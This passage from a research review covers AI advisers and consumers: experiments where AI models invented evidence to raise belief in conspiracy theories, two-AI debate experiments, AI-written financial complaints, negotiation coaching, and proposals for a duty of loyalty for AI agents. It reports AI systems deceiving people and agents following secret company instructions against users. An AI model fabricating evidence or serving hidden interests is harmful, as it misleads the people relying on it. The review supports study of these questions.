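Someone also has to impose an accuracy rule. In the fourth study, which allowed the AIs to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

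More educated participants were slightly harder to move in either direction. The estimate was 1.6 points per standard deviation of education (p = .042), which is small compared with the total gap between the two instructions, 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 among the most movable. Education is also only a rough measure of knowledge about a particular theory. People who trusted AI moved more, and frequent users moved less. The Canadian election experiment found weak evidence of the opposite for frequent users, so frequent use is still a poor predictor of who is protected.

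### Two AIs on opposite sides

An adviser can argue against the seller's claims instead of checking them, and let the buyer decide who is right. Researchers call this debate and study it mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known developments in science and technology. Their five experiments involved 507 people. Participants first chose between two statements, for example that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, or that it only supported exploratory research. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which was as likely to defend the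 false statement as the true one. Everyone then chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028), while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing because the researchers had recruited many people with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy would therefore have risen by almost 9 points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

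The COVID-19 experiment found a larger final advantage for debate. Rahman and colleagues had 68 people judge claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. The AIs could cite reference sources, and the participants could ask them questions. Separating the sessions in which the single adviser was right from those in which it was wrong gives a more useful comparison:

| Whom people consulted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
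|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Two opposing AIs | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Debate limits the damage a dishonest AI can do, but it also weakens an honest one. If the single adviser is right a share *p* of the time, the two arrangements are equally good when:

*84p + 37(1 − p) = 70, so p ≈ 0.7*

A buyer whose adviser is right more than about 70 percent of the time would do better to listen only to that adviser. Debate makes more sense when the buyer has no idea which AI to trust.

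Neither experiment tested whether less informed people gain more from debate. The closest measure is how sure people were beforehand, though an unsure person is not always a novice. Carro and colleagues found that less confident people improved by about 4 points more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate beat the single adviser by 20 points among people with low confidence, 10 with moderate confidence and 7 with high confidence. Much of that pattern comes from the single adviser's errors, since it talked 41 percent of the least confident people out of correct answers and only 27 percent of the most confident. Opposing arguments may therefore especially help unsure people, mainly by protecting them from a bad adviser.

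People's confidence after a debate was at least a useful sign of whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 74 percent of participants who were at least 75 percent confident were right, compared with 61 percent of the full pooled sample. A buyer who is still unsure after hearing both sides therefore has good reason to wait.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that if two equally skilled AIs lied to a listener for opposing sides, they would push him about equally hard in opposite directions. He might end up roughly where he started, no better informed. The debate experiments didn't test this case, because one side always defended the truth. The two AIs may also share an interest. If one shop's AI recommends a $400 camera and a rival's recommends a $380 one, each will criticize the other camera's autofocus, but neither has a reason to mention that the customer's phone already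 takes good enough pictures.

### Complaints written with AI

Outside the laboratory, AI has helped consumers argue with financial companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that forwards complaints to the companies concerned. By March 2024, software classified 9.8 percent of complaints as probably AI-written. Companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3 percent of these and 39.9 percent of those probably written by people.

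People who use AI may have different complaints from those who don't, so the researchers looked for differences in AI use that should be unrelated to a complaint's merits. They used internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home in the complainant's postcode area, both measured before ChatGPT existed. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT once other factors were held constant, but both predicted AI use afterwards. The researchers estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

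Three experiments with 1,010 people support the finding. Participants played complaint handlers and were more willing to pay compensation when ChatGPT had edited the complaint without changing its facts. Their willingness rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third. The edited complaints in the third experiment were no longer than the originals, so length may explain some of the benefit.

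Shin and colleagues call AI an equaliser because, after adjusting for the type of complaint and the area, the people who used it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. This is evidence about who used AI, but it doesn't show that weaker complainants gained more from using it. The unadjusted difference in relief, 9.4 points, is larger than the estimated effect, which suggests that AI users' complaints were in other respects more likely to succeed, because of their kind or the period they came from.

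Adoption figures by education are encouraging. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 19.9 percent of complaint text from less educated areas in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 17.4 percent from more educated areas. But the figure was 18.2 percent in highly urban areas and only 10.9 percent elsewhere.

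Combining these figures with the estimated effect on relief gives a rough idea of how far AI has changed the gaps, if each complaint gains equally:

| Comparison | Difference in AI use | Effect on the gap in relief |
|---|---|---|
| Less and more educated areas | 2.5 points | 0.17 points in favour of less educated areas |
| Highly urban and other areas | 7.3 points | 0.50 points in favour of highly urban areas |

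Both effects are tiny, and the one that favours cities is three times as large as the other. The figures describe areas rather than individuals, so the AI users in a less educated area could still be the graduates who live there. Other technology gaps may also favour people who already have an advantage. Shin and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, which concluded that unequal adoption of ChatGPT was making existing inequalities worse.

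The benefit may shrink as AI use spreads, because good writing will no longer make a complaint stand out, as with the proposals in the simulated job market. Companies might also discount complaints that look AI-written. Shin and colleagues suggest building AI help into the regulator's own complaint form, which would at least reach people who would never think to use a chatbot.

### Coaching people to negotiate

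An AI coach could make a novice better at bargaining even without AI help. *ACE* (2024) describes a coach developed from transcripts of negotiations between business students. People who received its feedback learned more about negotiating tactics over two practice negotiations than people who received none. Human coaching usually takes place in small, expensive seminars, so a cheap substitute could matter most to people who can't attend one.

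A good handbook may provide much of the same help as an AI adviser. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025), 267 people prepared for a difficult conversation at work, such as asking a boss for time off, with a specially designed AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. The AI coach played the boss so that people could rehearse, and it reduced their fear the most. But people found the handbook easier to use and felt more empowered by it. In interviews, some described the AI's advice as wordy and fragmented, whereas they could read the handbook at their own pace. The experiment measured how prepared people felt, so it doesn't show which kind of preparation leads to better results in the conversation itself.

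*AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, a research summary, describes an experiment with 120 experienced negotiators. When only one side had AI help, assisted buyers gained 48.2 percent more value than their counterparts, and assisted sellers gained 40.6 percent more. An unassisted person could therefore lose substantial value to an assisted one, but the experiment doesn't show that AI helps novices catch up. According to the summary, getting such results takes both negotiating skill and skill with AI, which would favour experts.

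*Not My Truce* (2026), a study of personality and AI coaching, notes that earlier research mostly asked whether coaching works on average, leaving it unclear who benefits. A field experiment at Hunan University could provide better evidence on financial outcomes. Its registry entry, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), describes 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on the used-goods marketplace Xianyu. The experiment was due to end in May 2026, but the entry still lists it as ongoing. If the researchers also record how often each buyer has haggled before, they could test whether AI help narrows the gap between experienced and novice buyers.

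### A duty of loyalty

Several groups want the law to require that a personal AI agent work for its user, modeled on fiduciary duty, the obligation of a doctor or trustee to put the other person's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for extending this duty to conversational AI on the basis of unequal expertise: a patient can't judge a diagnosis, so the law stops the doctor from exploiting that. The camera buyer depends on his adviser similarly.

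Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. It notes that no rule or standard method makes these companies disclose their conflicts of interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would add duties of care, good faith and candour. It argues that the case for such duties is strong when someone has used a general assistant for months and trusted it with personal information.

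Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is working on loyal agents with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Its *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes voluntary approaches the organisation has explored, including a pledge by companies to act as fiduciaries. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent to find the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare dishwashers by those criteria, regardless of what a manufacturer might pay for a recommendation.

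One legal objection is that the duty exists to restrain self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue interests of their own, but adds that they often fail to serve their users anyway. The company behind the agent does have interests, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that the company could give the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. The paper argues that a benefit the user misses as a result counts as a harm under agency law.

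Proving disloyalty is harder, because Bob will probably be happy with a slightly worse dishwasher. An auditor could send an agent the same request thousands of times, randomly changing which product pays a commission. If five dishwashers are equally likely to pay it, a loyal agent should choose the commissioned one about 20 percent of the time, as in the e-book experiments. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) sets out a framework for testing agents' loyalty from their observable behaviour.

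Someone has to pay for the adviser. A company that gives up $60 a year in commissions per user may charge a subscription of $5 a month instead. A novice who was losing $100 a year by using the sponsored adviser would be better off subscribing, but he may not know about that loss, so the subscription looks more expensive. Experts could end up paying for loyal advisers while novices stay with free, sponsored ones. A regulator or consumer organisation could fund a loyal adviser that is free to use, though taxpayers or members would pay for it.

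A loyal adviser also isn't necessarily competent, and a novice who relies on one is now trusting a different machine. Asking another AI to judge between them may not help. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Learning how earlier advice turned out can help people rely less on a bad adviser, but a buyer seldom finds out how good the camera he didn't choose would have been.

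An adviser built on the same model the seller uses can still correct deliberate falsehoods, as in the conspiracy experiments, but it will probably repeat the model's unintentional errors.
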